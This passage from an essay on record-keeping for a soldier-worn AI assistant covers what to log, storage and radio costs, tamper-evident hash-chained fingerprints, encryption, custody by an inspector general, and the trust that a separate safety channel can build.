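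The record has to preserve what she could see at the time, because she is legally judged on the information reasonably available to her when she acted. An investigator can enlarge and replay the picture and decide that the object was obviously a pipe, so he or she should first view the scene at the size and speed at which she saw it. Even an eye-tracking record could show only that her gaze passed over the rifleman in the doorway, not that she noticed him.

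The assistant should keep the few seconds of bio-signal recording that triggered an action or changed its display, and can delete the rest after a few minutes. If it misreads a soldier's brain signal, she could then use the recording to prove that she never pressed a switch or gave an order.

### Who holds the record and what it costs

Continuous video takes up most of the storage space. At 4 megabits a second, a twelve-hour patrol produces about 21.6 gigabytes per soldier, or 2.6 terabytes for a company of 120. Sending one soldier's video over a 1-megabit-a-second radio link would take 48 hours. Even without video, eight cues a minute, each with two 100-kilobyte pictures, would add up to about 1.2 gigabytes in twelve hours.

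The device should therefore store the record and transfer it by cable after the patrol. To make later tampering detectable, it can calculate a short digital fingerprint, *h*, from each new minute of records, *r*, and the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

*H* is a standard function whose output, called a fingerprint, changes completely if anyone changes even one character of the input.
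Transmitting a 32-byte fingerprint each minute uses only about 23 kilobytes over twelve hours. If someone later altered the label or the time of the order, the new fingerprints would not match the ones already sent. The fingerprints cannot expose data that was false when the device recorded it, so independent testers still have to check the recording software.

Extra transmissions can help an enemy locate a soldier, so the device should send each fingerprint with messages it would transmit anyway. It also needs to encrypt the stored record, because a captured device could otherwise reveal the squad's route and the assistant's weaknesses. Soldiers may need to erase the record before capture. The fingerprints would then prove that the record had existed, but investigators could not recover its contents.

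An office outside the soldier's chain of command should hold the full record, because the battalion commander may be one of the people under investigation. An inspector general, who investigates misconduct within the armed forces, would be suitable. The battalion could keep a read-only copy for training and repairs. The developer needs the pictures, scores and software settings to find a fault, but not the soldier's name or heart rate. It should never hold the only copy. A soldier accused of wrongdoing must have access to the entire record, including the parts that help the defence.

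The remaining problem is that soldiers may not trust the recorder. Those who think that every glance could become evidence may hesitate in a fight or look for ways to disable it. Armed forces already deal with a similar concern after aircraft accidents by separating safety investigations into causes from legal investigations into fault. An army could do the same with the assistant by giving prosecutors access to the automatic log of a shooting but barring them from using a soldier's voluntary report of a near miss against that soldier. Some careless acts would go unpunished, but the army would learn about more false labels before anyone fired a weapon because of one.
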